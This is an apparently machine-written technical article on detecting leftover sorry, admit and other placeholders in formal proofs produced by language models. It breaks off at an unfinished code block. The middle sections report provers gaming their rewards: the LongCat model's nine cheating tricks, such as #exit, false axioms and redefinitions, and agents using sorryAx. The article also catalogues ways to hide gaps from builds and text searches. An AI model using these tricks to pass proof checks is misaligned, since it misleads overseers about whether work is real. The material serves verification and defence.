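# Detecting leftover sorry, admit and other placeholders in machine-generated formal proofs

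## What is a placeholder in a formal proof, and why do checkers accept it?

A proof assistant is a program for writing definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language and checking the proofs mechanically. Lean, Isabelle and Coq (now officially the Rocq Prover) are widely used. Mathematicians have used Lean to formalise Carleson's theorem on Fourier series, and a larger project on Fermat's Last Theorem is under way. Language models also write formal proofs. Their developers rely on the proof assistant to identify correct attempts and to supply the reward in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model gets credit for outputs that pass a test.

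All three systems also let an author leave out part of a proof. A placeholder is a term or command that makes the proof assistant treat an unproved goal (a statement that still needs a proof) as proved, or drop it, so that the author can work on the rest. In Lean and Isabelle the usual placeholder is `sorry`; in Coq it is `admit` or `Admitted`. A file with placeholders can pass through the proof assistant without an error. This is useful to someone halfway through a long proof, but less so to anyone who receives thousands of proofs from a language model and wants to know which are complete.

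### From the author's text to the environment

The source text of a formal proof leaves out most types, uses notation from libraries, and often gives the proof indirectly, as a series of short commands for constructing it, called tactics. The elaborator, which is the large part of a proof assistant, turns this text into a complete formal term. The kernel, which is the small part, then checks the term against the rules of the logic. In Lean and Coq, a statement is a type and a proof of it is a term of that type, so the kernel checks a proof by checking that the term has the right type.

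If the check succeeds, the system adds a declaration (a named definition, theorem or axiom) to the environment, the store of all declarations accepted so far, including those from imported files. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation*, Lean processes a file one command at a time. It reads a command, elaborates it, makes the necessary kernel checks and updates its state before reading the next. Each theorem can therefore cite everything above it. At the end of the file, Lean saves the additions to disk, and other files can import them.

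This division of labour keeps the trusted part small. A faulty tactic may construct a wrong term, but the kernel will reject it. Lean's kernel is a compact C++ program, and developers can compare it with independent versions written in Rust and in Lean itself.

The kernel also rejects terms with holes in them. During elaboration, metavariables stand for the parts of a proof that the elaborator has not yet found, and according to Lean's documentation of the environment, a declaration cannot contain any. An author who wants to keep a half-finished theorem therefore has to fill each hole with a term of the required type.

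### The axiom behind sorry

Lean fills the gap with an axiom, a named statement that the system accepts without proof. The statement must be well formed, but the *Axioms* chapter of Lean's reference manual warns that Lean cannot check whether new axioms are consistent. In the chapter's example, an author declares `False`, the proposition that by design has no proof, as an axiom and derives 2 = 5 from it in one line.

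Lean comes with seven standard axioms. Three of them are part of how people ordinarily do mathematics in Lean: `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`. Another three record that a proof trusted Lean's compiler to carry out a calculation. The remaining one is `sorryAx`:

```lean
sorryAx {α : Sort u} (synthetic := true) : α
```

For any type α, `sorryAx` supplies a term of type α. If α is the statement 2 + 2 = 5, the result is a term of type 2 + 2 = 5, which is a proof of that statement. `sorry` in a source file stands for such a term, and the kernel accepts it because it has the right type.

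The kernel is working correctly when it accepts `sorry`. It checks that a proof follows from the declarations in the environment, which include `sorryAx`, but not whether anyone should have used that axiom. In a 2024 reply to a beginner on the Lean community's chat server, Kyle Miller explained that `sorry` strictly speaking invokes an axiom that proves anything, and that users treat it as an unfinished proof only by convention.

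The axiom's second argument, `synthetic`, marks whether the proof's author wrote the term or Lean's elaborator inserted it. Lean's *Utilities for creating and recognizing sorry* explains that when part of a proof fails, the elaborator logs an error and may put a `sorryAx` term in its place.

### Direct and indirect dependence

A declaration depends on an axiom directly if the axiom occurs in its statement or proof term, and indirectly if it uses another declaration that depends on the axiom. Let U(d) be the set of declarations that occur in the statement or proof term of d. Then the set A(d) of axioms on which d depends consists of every axiom in A(e) for each e in U(d), plus d itself if d is an axiom. A Lean theorem d has no placeholder beneath it exactly when `sorryAx` is not in A(d).

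Indirect dependence is easy to overlook because Lean reports no error when a proof applies a lemma whose own proof is `sorry`. In *does lean use the proof of a lemma when applying it?*, the question that Miller answered, rzeta0 (2024) described an experiment with such a lemma. The lemma stated that for natural numbers a and b, either a ≤ b or b + 1 ≤ a, and its whole proof was `sorry`. An example below it stated that either a ≤ 2 or 3 ≤ a, and its proof only applied the lemma. Lean reported no error, though rzeta0 had expected the missing proof to cause one.

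Miller answered that applying a lemma uses only its statement, not its proof. (Definitions are different, since Lean sometimes has to unfold them.) Ignoring the proof causes no problem for a finished lemma, because the kernel checked it when the lemma entered the environment and does not need to check it again at every citation. But a lemma with `sorry` for a proof went through the same check, and later theorems can cite it on exactly the same terms. Kevin Buzzard added in the same thread that `sorry` is "viral": an axiom listing, which reports every axiom that a theorem relies on, directly or through other declarations, will still show it however many steps separate the theorem from the `sorry`.

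### Why authors leave gaps

People write `sorry` because they rarely write formal proofs from top to bottom. They state the main theorem, break it into intermediate claims, check that the claims together give the result, and then go back to prove the claims one at a time. The *Control flow* page of the Mathlib Manual, part of the documentation for Lean's main mathematical library, presents `sorry` as a temporary means of "stubbing-out incomplete parts of a proof" while keeping the skeleton syntactically correct. The page also covers `stop`, which discards the rest of a proof by applying `sorry` to every remaining goal and, like `sorry`, does not belong in a final proof.

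In shared projects, a placeholder also marks work that still needs to be done. *SorryDB* (Letson, Sarra and colleagues, 2026) collected open sorries from 78 public Lean projects as test problems for automated provers. Its January 2026 snapshot contains 5,663. More than half (3,099) come from projects that formalise particular theorems or theories, 1,037 from teaching materials, 797 from benchmarks, 616 from general libraries and 114 from software tools. One of them, under a lemma about division algebras in the Fermat project, has a comment beside it that sketches the missing argument.

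Letson and colleagues searched the tip of every branch, including works in progress, so many of the gaps in the total were never in a project's main version. They also lowered the total by removing duplicates, gaps that called for a definition instead of a proof, and projects that failed to build. A single repository, Google DeepMind's collection of formally stated conjectures, accounts for 1,698 entries, or three in ten. Even so, normal practice is clear enough. In the Carleson project, the count of open sorries rose sharply whenever the team added a new section, then fell gradually as contributors filled in the proofs.

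It is harder to say why a given gap is still open. Letson and colleagues suppose that contributors left each one because it needed insight, a missing lemma or a reorganisation of the code. That can't be true of every gap, since a fixed list of standard tactics, with no language model, closed 8.4% of a sample of 1,000. The best single system in their tests, an agent built on Gemini Flash 3, closed 30.3%, and all the systems together closed 35.7%. Nobody knows how many of the rest are impossible to close, because a `sorry` can replace the proof of a false statement as well as a true one.

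Machine provers do this too. One task in the collection is to prove that if a random path is right-continuous and has left limits, then its squared norm has both properties. Goedel Prover, a model trained specifically for Lean, wrote a sensible-looking series of intermediate claims, but used `sorry` in place of a proof for four of them and for the conclusion. One of the four was that the squared norm is left-continuous, which can be false if the path has a jump. The attempt might have been worth discussing as a colleague's sketch, but it did not prove the theorem.

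### What each placeholder leaves behind

The placeholders differ most in what remains in the environment after the system processes them. The table follows the *Lean 4 tactic index* for Lean's `admit` and the *Proof handling* chapter of the Coq manual for `Admitted` and `Abort`.

| System | Placeholder | What it does | What the environment holds afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean | `sorry` | Fills one goal with `sorryAx` | The theorem under its own name, with `sorryAx` inside its proof |
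| Lean | `admit` | Shorthand for `exact sorry` | The same as for `sorry` |
| Coq | `admit` | Gives up one goal; the proof must then end in `Admitted` | Nothing until `Admitted`, then the whole statement as an axiom |
| Coq | `Admitted` | Gives up the whole proof | The statement as an axiom, under the theorem's name |
| Coq | `Abort` | Cancels the proof | Nothing |
| Isabelle | `sorry` | Skips the proof | The statement as a theorem, with a mark that shows the skipped proof |
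| Isabelle | `oops` | Abandons the proof | Nothing |

Placeholders differ mainly in whether they record the statement as if the author had proved it or record nothing. Lean's `sorry` and `admit`, Coq's `Admitted` and Isabelle's `sorry` all record the statement, so later theorems can cite it and inherit the gap. To find the gap, a checker has to trace dependencies from the theorem of interest down to the axioms (or, in Isabelle, to the marks).

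In Lean, every `sorry` depends on one shared axiom, so a checker can search a proof's dependencies for that one name. The finished parts of the proof stay in the term around the `sorry`. In Coq, `Admitted` creates a new axiom each time, named after the theorem, and assumes the entire statement even if only a small part of the proof was missing. Because the axiom's name varies, a checker for Coq has to compare the axioms it finds with an allowlist, the fixed set of axioms that a finished proof may use.

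`Abort` and `oops` require an existence check instead. Neither leaves a theorem for later proofs to cite, so neither can contaminate a later theorem. But suppose a Coq file proves ten lemmas properly, states the target theorem at the end, and closes it with `Abort`, where `Qed`, the command that normally ends a Coq proof, would have produced an error about saving an incomplete proof. The file compiles and every theorem in the environment is sound, but the target is not among them. A checker that inspects only the dependencies of the theorems it finds would report no problem, so it must also check that a theorem with the target's name and statement exists.

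### A helper lemma and a main theorem

A two-theorem Lean file is enough to show how a recorded gap travels:

```lean
theorem helper : 2 + 2 = 5 := by
  sorry

theorem main_result : 4 = 5 := helper
```

When Lean reads the first command, the elaborator turns `sorry` into a `sorryAx` term of type `2 + 2 = 5`, the kernel accepts the term, and Lean adds `helper` to the environment. Lean also prints a warning that the declaration uses `sorry`.

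Lean then reads the second command, where the goal is 4 = 5 and the proposed proof is `helper`, whose statement is 2 + 2 = 5. Since 2 + 2 computes to 4, the kernel treats the two statements as the same, and `main_result` enters the environment too, this time without a warning. According to Lean's documentation of the step that adds declarations, the warning is for declarations that contain `sorryAx`. The proof term of `main_result` contains only the name `helper`, so it depends on `sorryAx` indirectly, through `helper`.

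The same limit applies to `hasSorry`, a function that Lean programmers can use to test a term for placeholders. Widdershoven (2026) wanted a program to check whether a student's definition of a set contained `sorry` anywhere, and Aaron Liu replied that `hasSorry` does not check the declarations that the term uses. Lean's editor does not help with `main_result` either. It puts blue double check marks next to a theorem once the kernel has accepted its proof, and the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that these appear even when a dependency contains an explicit `sorry`.

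Unlike 4 = 5, the helper lemma in a real submission is likely to be a plausible technical claim, one of dozens, and may even be true. The main theorem that relies on it has a short, tidy proof, and the checker gives no warning for the theorem itself.

### The detection problem

A checker must decide whether a submission proves the target theorem with no gaps in the proof or in anything it depends on. After the proof assistant has processed the submission, the environment must contain a theorem with the target's name and exactly the target's statement, and that theorem must depend, directly or indirectly, only on axioms on the allowlist. A proof without gaps does not establish that the formal statement expresses what its author meant.

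Both conditions concern the target theorem and what it depends on, so rejecting every file that contains `sorry` would reject good proofs when the `sorry` is only in an abandoned lemma that nothing uses. Inspecting the target theorem without its dependencies would wrongly accept `main_result`.

The difficulty of the problem also depends on where the proof came from. The Lean Language Reference distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes and bugs, from malicious ones, which are designed to mislead the user or exploit the system. It groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with the malicious ones. Even without any intent to deceive, a prover that searches for whatever passes a check can produce the same code as a person trying to cheat.

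In their experiments, Letson and colleagues could not treat a successful build as success at the task, because a Lean project builds even with `sorry` in it. They also could not require a file with no sorries, because each task was to fill one gap among several. They therefore required that the modified file compile, that the number of reported sorries fall by exactly one, and that the goals of the remaining sorries stay unchanged. The agentic systems got around this check using `sorryAx`, so the team added a script that removes it. They suggested stronger checking tools as an improvement for later versions.

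## Why can a proof with a placeholder look clean to a text search or a build?

The two easiest ways to check a Lean submission are to search its source for words such as `sorry` and to see whether it builds. Both catch plenty of unfinished proofs. But a text search covers only the words in the files it reads, and a build can succeed with gaps in the proof because Lean reports a `sorry` as a warning instead of an error. Neither check traces the target theorem's dependencies down to the axioms.

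### Searching for banned words

A word search doesn't require a copy of Lean, takes a fraction of a second and doesn't run any of the submission's code. It would have caught the Goedel Prover attempt described above, where `sorry` appears five times in the source.

A text search also rejects good proofs, because it cannot tell code from other text. A finished file may contain the comment `-- no sorry left`, or a string or longer name that includes the word. A search for `admit` anywhere rejects a lemma called `admits_limit`. A search that ignores case would also reject `notSorry`, a theorem with no placeholder in its proof that Hanson (2026) posted in *Why does this declaration use `sorry`?*. Matching only whole words would accept these names, but it would also miss `sorryAx`, which the agents in Letson and colleagues' experiments used to get around the check.

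Removing comments before the search helps only if the program identifies them exactly as Lean does. Lean's block comments run from `/-` to `-/` and can be nested, but the same characters inside a string do not start a comment. A crude comment stripper will treat the string `"/-"` as the start of a comment and delete the code up to the next `-/`, including any `sorry` there.

A text search's misses matter more than its false alarms. Some happen because the list of search terms is incomplete. Lean's `stop` tactic leaves the same gaps as `sorry`, but the author's file contains only the word `stop`. Others happen because the search covers too few files. If `helper` from the two-theorem example is in an imported file, a search of the main file finds nothing. Buzzard (2018), in *detecting sorry*, described an early case in which a definition of affine schemes, from algebraic geometry, had a `sorry`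 three definitions further down. He had expected to spot it in his editor, but the commands that print a definition and its type did not show it. Patrick Massot replied that building the project would.

A tactic can also produce a placeholder by itself. `apply?` searches the library for lemmas that might apply to a goal. If it finds only partial matches, it prints them as suggestions and closes the goal with `sorryAx`, so the source shows only `apply?`. Inoue (2024) warned in *intentional `sorry`* that `aesop`, a general proof-search tactic, may use `sorryAx` without notice. Hanson found a theorem that depended on `sorryAx` although its entire proof was `rfl`, the standard proof that two sides of an equation compute to the same value. The theorem's statement involved a function that hands a calculation to Lean's compiler. A scanner can ban `apply?` because finished proofs don't need it, but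 banning `rfl` or `aesop` would reject many good proofs.

### A macro with a harmless name

A macro is a rule that makes Lean replace one piece of syntax with another. Two lines in one file are enough to hide a gap from anyone who searches only the other:

```lean
-- Tools.lean
axiom routine {P : Prop} : P
macro "finish_algebra" : tactic => `(tactic| exact routine)

-- Main.lean
import Tools
theorem target : 2 + 2 = 5 := by
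  finish_algebra
```

Lean replaces `finish_algebra` in `Main.lean` with `exact routine`. The axiom `routine`, like `sorryAx`, proves any proposition, so the kernel accepts the result. `Main.lean` contains no suspicious words such as `sorry` or `admit`. Lean also prints no placeholder warning, because that warning is for `sorryAx` and this proof uses `routine` instead. Inoue tried the same construction and saw no warning.

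If the macro expanded to `sorry` instead, a search of `Main.lean` would still find nothing, but Lean would print its usual warning for `target`. Searching both files for the word `axiom` would expose the version above. But in a reply to Rute (2025), in *What are all the checks in Mathlib*, Yury Kudryashov noted that an author could sneak an axiom in through metaprogramming.

People have honest reasons to write such macros. When Le Roux (2021), in *Turn off "declaration uses sorry"*, asked how to silence Lean's messages, Johan Commelin recommended a file in Mathlib's repository that provided `todo` as a quiet substitute for `sorry`. According to Kyle Miller, the tests for Lean and Mathlib declare an axiom called `test_sorry` for the same purpose. A language model's training data may well have included public code with this pattern, so finding it in a submission does not prove an intent to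 cheat.

A macro can also stop the build from reporting any gaps while leaving the word `sorry` in the source, so a text search still finds them all. Tomas Skrivan, replying to Dillies (2025) in *Silent sorry*, posted one that redefines `sorry` to stand for a custom axiom.

### The benchmark with 19 banned tokens

One response to these weaknesses is to combine several simple checks. In February 2026, *zero-trust AI benchmark* (Hatfield, 2026) introduced a benchmark of 297 unsolved conjectures from Google DeepMind's collection of formal statements. The pipeline banned 19 tokens, including `sorry`, `admit` and `native_decide` (a tactic that trusts Lean's compiler with a calculation). It also compiled each proof with warnings treated as errors and checked its axiom listing. Hatfield could afford to run only one model, Gemini 3 Flash, on all 297 problems, and reported that it produced one verified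 proof, in 178 seconds, of a problem attributed to the mathematician Ben Green.

Commelin asked in reply whether Hatfield knew of Comparator, the recommended tool for checking machine-generated proofs, which compares a submission with a trusted statement. Adomas Baliuka objected to the name "zero trust" because Lean code can appear to prove a theorem in ways that these checks would not catch. Hatfield agreed that the name did not fit the first version. The pipeline suited a prover that was not trying to cheat, but a submission could still redefine the concepts in a statement or change the statement itself.

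Paul Lezeau pointed out that the verified proof's formal statement was a trivial upper bound already in the literature, rather than Green's problem. The bound had the wrong tag in DeepMind's collection. Hatfield promised to withdraw the claim. Nothing in the discussion suggests that the proof contained a placeholder, and an ordinary `sorry` would have had little chance of passing, because the checks included an axiom listing as well as a search for banned words.

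### What a build reports

Lean's standard build tool is Lake. The command `lake build` compiles a project's files, saves the results and returns an exit code, which is 0 if the build succeeded. Its log messages have four levels: trace, information, warning and error. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lake*, only an error makes a build fail by default.

A `sorry` produces only a warning in Lean, so a build can still succeed. Achim (2023), in *error out on `sorry`*, wanted Lean to fail on files with gaps and found that it printed a warning and returned exit code 0. The same thing happened in the larger Fermat project, where Kevin Buzzard posted the output of a build to Dillies's thread in March 2025, with the `sorry` warnings filtered out. Near the end, the axioms listed for a theorem in the project's top-level file included `sorryAx`, and the next line was "Build completed successfully."

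Two settings turn the warning into a failure. `lake build --wfail`, short for `--fail-level=warning`, fails the build if the log contains any warning. Lean itself has a `warningAsError` option. In an example from Mac Malone, `lean -DwarningAsError=true` printed "declaration uses 'sorry'" as an error.

These names are easy to get wrong. Renison (2026), in *Style checks in my repo*, tried `-werror` and `--wErr` on the advice of an AI system, and neither worked. Renison then found `--wfail` in the documentation and reported that Lake accepted it but it did not seem to work either. Nobody in the thread explained why. The report contradicts the manual and comes from one user, but running the command on a file with a deliberate `sorry` is a quick way to check it before relying on it.

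Both settings apply to every warning, so an unused variable can fail the build even when the proof is complete. They are also hard to use in projects with deliberate gaps. Inoue wanted to use `--wfail` to catch other problems, but the intentional sorries made the build fail every time.

A stricter flag, `--iofail`, also makes the build fail on information messages. Buzzard argued in Rute's thread that Mathlib would never have accepted a proof that used `apply?`, because its automated checks reject tactics that print such messages. But an axiom listing is also an information message, so a file that prints its own listing fails under `--iofail` even if the listing is clean.

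Many training pipelines send code to the Lean REPL instead of using Lake's log. The REPL is a program that keeps Lean running and returns results as JSON. Its reply contains Lean's messages and a field called `sorries`, which gives the position and goal of each `sorry` in the submitted code so that a prover can work on the open goals. An empty `sorries` field means only that the REPL found no `sorry` in the submitted code. The field does not cover gaps in imported files, custom axioms, or goals that a tactic such as `apply?` closed by itself.

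*LongCat-Flash-Prover* (Wang, Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a 560-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Meituan that writes Lean proofs. The team's server returned one of three verdicts: PASS for code with no errors and no unproved statements, SORRY for code whose only fault was an unproved statement, and FAIL for code with errors. To test a newly formalised statement, the team added `:= by sorry` to it and looked for SORRY, while a finished proof had to get PASS.

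### How warnings get lost

A build that fails on warnings catches `sorry` only if Lean issues the warning. Users with many deliberate gaps have long wanted to turn it off, as they said in discussions that Inoue and Dillies started. The option `warn.sorry` now lets them. Dillies (2026), in *Per-folder leanOptions*, wanted to disable the warning for files of open conjectures in DeepMind's collection and keep it on for files of prerequisites. A project can turn it off in its configuration, and a submission can do so with one line, `set_option warn.sorry false`. After that, `--wfail` and `warningAsError` no longer make the build fail on `sorry`.

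Miller had raised this concern before the option existed, asking whether it might break grading scripts that assumed students couldn't turn the warning off. In Inoue's thread, Miller also pointed out that Mathlib could rely on the warning for `sorry` and on a separate rule against new axioms, but that a silent `sorry` would need an extra check.

Placing the command `#guard_msgs (drop warning) in` before a theorem also silences the `sorry` warning, because it discards all of that theorem's warnings. Mario Carneiro wrote a short file that adds a hook to Lean's handling of declarations and removes the `sorry` warnings before they are displayed. When Carneiro tried it on the Fermat project in June 2025, the build output was clean except for the axiom listing in the top-level file, which still showed `sorryAx`.

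Lean also withholds the warning in some cases without any request from the author. It does not add one for a `sorryAx` that the elaborator inserted after a failure, because, according to Lean's documentation, it assumes that an error is already in the log. Usually one is, and the build fails. But the code that inserts the placeholder is responsible for logging the error, and if it fails to do so, the gap may leave no message. (A bug in `apply?` also suppressed the warning, in proofs by the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2.)

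Wieser (2025), in *sorry warning not shown when Elab.async is disabled*, found a case in which the warning for one theorem depended on the theorem before it. Both theorems stated `False`, and both proofs had `sorry` inside `as_aux_lemma`, which moves part of a proof into a separate auxiliary lemma. With asynchronous elaboration switched off, Lean warned about the first theorem but not the second. Wieser attributed this to Lean reusing the first theorem's auxiliary lemma, and Miller added that Lean looks up these lemmas by their statement and ignores their proof. The second theorem then depends on `sorryAx` only indirectly, like `main_result` in the earlier example. A checker that rejects any file with a warning would still catch this file, but one that looks only for warnings about the target theorem might miss it.

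Even when Lean prints the warning, a script can miss it, most simply by reading only the exit code. In January 2025, `lean-action`, a standard component for building Lean projects automatically on GitHub, did this by default because it inherited Lake's settings. Letson (2025), in *Changing `lean-action` to fail on lake warnings by default*, was reluctant to change the default, partly because some projects have acceptable warnings, and suggested adding `--wfail` to the template for new projects instead.

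A script that searches the log for a warning depends on Lean's exact wording. In Achim's thread, the warning puts `sorry` in straight quotation marks, and Damiano Testa's 2025 filter for hiding these warnings matches exactly that form. In Hanson's output from January 2026, `sorry` is in backticks, so a grading script with the same search pattern would find nothing and pass the file. Carneiro's hook avoids the problem by checking for the `hasSorry` tag that Lean attaches to the message.

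A script may also check too few files. Running `lean` on one file produces messages for that file only, because its imports are already compiled. `lake lean` builds the imports first, but it passes extra arguments to `lean` only for the named file, so passing `warningAsError` this way does not affect a `sorry` in an imported file.

A full `lake build` repeats warnings from unchanged files, because Lake saves each file's log and replays it in later builds. But the Lean community's *Did you prove it?* explains that `lake build` normally reaches a file only if the project's root file imports it, directly or indirectly. Lake never compiles files outside that chain of imports, so theorems in them produce neither errors nor warnings.

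According to the Lean Language Reference, building the theorem's file without errors or warnings gives the same guarantee as the blue double check marks in the editor, which do not rule out a `sorry` in a dependency.

Mathlib nevertheless relies on the warning, together with human review. Kudryashov told Rute that reviewers would decline any contribution that declares an axiom, and that they also read the metaprogramming code. Kudryashov said this worked well as long as nobody was deliberately trying to fool the reviewers, but did not claim it was a complete guarantee. A training pipeline that accepts thousands of proofs has no human reviewers to make these checks.

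### Stopping the file early with #exit

The command `#exit` makes Lean ignore the rest of a file. If a submission places `#exit` between its imports and the target theorem, any text can follow the theorem statement as its proof, and Lean will report no error and no `sorry`. Lean also doesn't add the theorem to the environment, but a text comparison with the original problem still finds the statement word for word.

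Wang and colleagues discovered this trick during reinforcement learning. Their reward required the code to compile and the target theorem's statement to match the original, but it let the model edit everything else in the file. Around the 80th training step, the share of attempts that passed rose suddenly. The team investigated and found nine kinds of invalid proof, which they illustrated with a problem from the 2025 Putnam competition:

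1. Replacing the theorem's statement with a trivial one under the same name.
2. Stopping the file with `#exit` before the theorem.
3. Declaring an axiom, such as `axiom cheat_axiom : False`, and deriving the theorem from it.
4. Adding macros, notation or other syntax that bypasses normal elaboration.
5. Using the `unsafe` or `partial` modifiers to allow circular reasoning, in which the theorem helps to prove itself.
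6. Adding a global variable that brings in a contradictory assumption.
7. Redefining a concept from the statement, for example making a power function always return 0.
8. Adding a local instance that changes the meaning of a symbol, for example making every number divide every other.
9. Changing a definition supplied with the problem, for example setting the year to 15 instead of 2025.

Using `#exit` or a false axiom leaves the target without a proof. Most of the other tricks change what the theorem says, so Lean may accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. Baliuka knew of no such cheating by language models on benchmarks in February 2026, but told Hatfield that it might appear once reinforcement learning used direct feedback from a proof assistant. Wang and colleagues reported such cheating in March.

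To fix this, the team used a small lexer and parser that turn Lean source into an abstract syntax tree, a structured representation of the code, and compare the submission's tree with that of the original problem. This still checks only the source, but unlike a word search it can distinguish commands from comments. Because a Lean file can extend the language's grammar, an outside parser is reliable only if the file adds no syntax of its own. This is another reason to reject unexpected macros and notation.

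The team tested the method on 1,024 training problems. Of the cheating model's proofs, 1,003 compiled without errors or gaps, and 999 of those also kept the target statement, but only 286 passed the tree comparison. The team then resumed training from step 80 with the repaired reward. The retrained model produced fewer proofs that compiled (715) but more that passed every check (499).

These totals do not show how many of the cheating model's 713 rejected proofs used `#exit`, or how often the comparison rejected a sound proof. It may have rejected some, since it also removed 203 of the retrained model's proofs, and a harmless addition to a file can break a strict rule about its contents. Even `axiom` is sometimes legitimate. When LongCat-Flash-Prover works on a long proof, its own system presents the lemmas it has already proved to the model as axioms, without their proofs, to save space.

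Simpler measures also catch `#exit`. A scanner can ban the word, and `--wfail` makes the build fail because Lean logs a warning, "using 'exit' to interrupt Lean". Buzzard's build of the Fermat project printed this warning for two files. A verdict based only on errors and sorries would ignore it. Adding an axiom listing to the end of the submission does not help, because Lean never reaches it, and a script that only searches the output for `sorryAx` will find nothing wrong. The listing has to run from a separate file, and the checker has to count a missing theorem as a failure.

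A macro can have the same effect without `#exit`. Kim Morrison wrote in Rute's thread that a macro of a couple of lines can turn all later theorems into commands that do nothing. The theorems are then absent from the environment, and Lean has no `sorry` or `#exit` to warn about. Morrison added that it is easy to write a program that checks whether a theorem with a given name and type exists.

The table compares a search of the submitted file for the words `sorry` and `admit` with a full project build that uses `--wfail`. An ordinary `lake build` would exit successfully in every row.

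| Hiding place | Word search of the submitted file | Build with `--wfail` |
|---|---|---|
| `sorry` in the target's own proof | Catches it | Catches it |
| `sorry` in an imported project file | Misses it | Catches it |
| `stop` in the target's proof | Misses it unless the list includes `stop` | Catches it |
| Imported macro that expands to `sorry` | Misses it | Catches it |
| Imported macro that uses a custom axiom | Misses it | Misses it |
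| `apply?` that leaves a gap | Misses it unless the list includes `apply?` | Catches it, unless a bug suppresses the warning |
| `sorry` with `warn.sorry` switched off | Catches it | Misses it |
| `sorry` in a submitted file that the build does not reach | Catches it | Misses it |
| `#exit` before the target theorem | Misses it unless the list includes `#exit` | Catches it |
| Imported macro that makes later theorems do nothing | Misses it | Misses it |

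## How does listing a theorem's axioms reveal a placeholder in Lean?

In Lean, `#print axioms` lists the axioms a theorem depends on. If the theorem or anything it depends on uses `sorry`, the list includes `sorryAx`. The command works on the terms in the environment, which contain no macros or comments, and does not use the source text or the build log.

### The algorithm

The command relies on a function called `collectAxioms`. In Lean's documentation, its purpose is to "collect all axioms transitively used by a constant", where a constant is anything with a name in the environment, such as a theorem, definition, axiom or type. The documentation of an older version of Lean shows how the function is organised. It keeps a set of the names it has visited and an array of the axioms it has found, and it calls a recursive function, `collect`, on one name at a time:

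1. If the name is already in the visited set, stop. Otherwise add it.
2. Find the declaration with that name in the environment.
3. If the declaration is an axiom, add its name to the array.
4. Collect every constant that occurs in the declaration's type and, if it has one, in its value. For a theorem, the type is the statement and the value is the proof.
5. Repeat from step 1 for each of those constants.

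When no names are left, the array contains the set A(d) from the first section. Older versions did not apply step 4 to axioms, so they could miss axioms that other axioms refer to. Lean's developers fixed this bug, according to release notes in the Lean Language Reference.

The visited set keeps the search short. Suppose a theorem rests on thirty layers of two lemmas each, and every lemma cites both lemmas in the layer below. More than a billion paths lead from the theorem to the bottom layer, but there are only 60 lemmas to visit. Lean also avoids repetition within a single term, because the function that finds the constants in an expression processes each constant once, however often it occurs. The search is also fast because it only follows names and does not check any proofs.

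For the two-theorem example, in which `helper` claims 2 + 2 = 5 with `sorry` as its proof and `main_result` derives 4 = 5 from it, the search runs as follows:

| Declaration visited | New constants in its type | New constants in its value | Axioms found so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| `main_result` | `Eq`, `Nat` and the constants behind the numerals | `helper` | none |
| `Eq`, `Nat` and the others | Nothing that leads to an axiom | Nothing that leads to an axiom | none |
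| `helper` | The constants behind `+` | `sorryAx` and the constants in its arguments | none |
| `sorryAx` | `Bool` and its default value | It has no value | `sorryAx` |

Lean then prints `'main_result' depends on axioms: [sorryAx]`. The search found the axiom through `helper`, and would have found it even if `helper` were in an imported file.

In a discussion that Rute (2025) started in *A better Lean checker*, Thomas Zhu stated precisely what the list should guarantee. If the function returns the axioms a₁, …, aₙ, with statements A₁, …, Aₙ, for a theorem with statement C, then A₁ → … → Aₙ → C should have a proof that uses no axioms. For `main_result`, this gives the true but useless implication that if every type has a term, then 4 = 5.

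### An allowlist instead of a search for sorryAx

A script could run `#print axioms` and reject the theorem if `sorryAx` appears in the output. This check catches ordinary placeholders but would accept the macro example from the previous section, whose listing contains only `routine`.

Adding `routine` to the list of banned names would not help for long, because an author can give an axiom any name. In *Alias for sorry* (Dvořák, 2022), a user wanted several versions of `sorry` with different names, to tell them apart in the axiom listing. Reid Barton replied that one could declare `sorry2`, `sorry3` and so on as axioms, but that it would be more sensible to turn each unproved lemma into an axiom with the same statement. That is a reasonable way to organise unfinished work, but a search for `sorryAx` will not find these axioms.

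An allowlist of acceptable axioms avoids the problem. The Lean community's guidelines require the listed axioms to be a subset of `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`, so a proof that depends on any other axiom fails, whatever that axiom is called. `propext` makes equivalent propositions equal, `Classical.choice` picks an element from any type known to be non-empty, and `Quot.sound` makes related elements equal in a quotient. Many proofs need only one or two of these, and some need none, so a shorter or empty list is also acceptable.

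Recent changes to `native_decide` have made lists of banned names even less practical. Its proofs used to depend on the shared axiom `Lean.trustCompiler`, but according to the Lean Language Reference, the tactic has introduced a separate axiom for each calculation since version 4.29. In an example from the reference's *Axioms* chapter, the axiom for a proof that the numbers from 0 to 1,000 add up to 500,500 is called `bigSum._native.native_decide.ax_1`. `#check` shows the exact statement of such an axiom, which was impossible with a shared one. An automatic checker that permits these axioms should inspect their statements too, because an author could give a false axiom a similar name.

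Whether to permit compiled calculations in proofs is a policy choice. The Lean Language Reference describes them as generally trustworthy inside well-tested tactics such as `bv_decide`, but warns that general use can produce invalid proofs wherever the compiled code and the kernel give different results. The three-axiom allowlist rejects both kinds of use.

The allowlist also rejects some legitimate proofs. Rute pointed out that some problems in CombiBench, a combinatorics benchmark, use their own axioms, and that a large project may want to check that a theorem is complete except for lemmas deliberately left open. In either case, the person who sets the problem can add specific axiom names to the allowlist in advance. Adding `sorryAx` would defeat the purpose, because every `sorry` uses it and the listing would not distinguish a permitted gap from a new one. Open lemmas therefore have to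 be declared as separate, named axioms.

### Turning the listing into a test

An ordinary build succeeds whatever `#print axioms` prints, but the command `#guard_msgs` can turn the listing into a test. The author writes the expected message in a comment above it, and Lean compares this with what the next command prints. Lean's *Axioms* chapter describes the technique, and a small test looks like this:

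```lean
theorem conj_swap (p q : Prop) : (p ∧ q) = (q ∧ p) :=
  propext And.comm

/-- info: 'conj_swap' depends on axioms: [propext] -/
#guard_msgs in
#print axioms conj_swap
```

If the two messages match, Lean consumes the message, so the test also passes under `--iofail`. If they differ, Lean reports an error and an ordinary `lake build` fails. The chapter recommends the test mainly to catch updates to other people's libraries that add a dependence on a new axiom.

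The test passes only if the list matches exactly. If the expected list includes `Classical.choice` and a rewritten proof no longer needs that axiom, the test fails even though the proof now assumes less. The option `substring := true` relaxes the comparison, but it is a poor choice here because an expected message that ends after `[propext` would also match `[propext, sorryAx]`.

For thousands of submissions that each use different axioms, it is easier to call `collectAxioms` from a program and compare its result with the allowlist:

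```lean
import Lean
import Submission
open Lean

run_cmd do
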